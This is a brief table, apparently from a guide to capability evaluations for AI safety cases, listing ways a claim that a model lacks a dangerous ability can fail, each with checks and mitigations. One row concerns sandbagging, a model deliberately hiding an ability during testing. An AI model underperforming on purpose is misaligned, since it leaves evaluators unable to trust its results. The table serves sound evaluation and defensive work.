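| Under-elicitation | Did the evaluators match the tools, budget and skill of the attacker in the claim? | Limit the claim to a weaker attacker, or demand a larger margin. |
| Slip | How many runs were there, and how good was the best one? | Use an upper bound that allows for the attacker's number of attempts. |
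| Sandbagging | Did the score stay low after training on the task? Has that training worked on models built to hide a similar ability? | Assume that some chance of hidden ability remains, however many times the model failed. |
| Missing ability | Does the model fail easier versions too, and do its scores fall as the tasks get harder? | Treat the capability as present, or rest the case on safeguards. |
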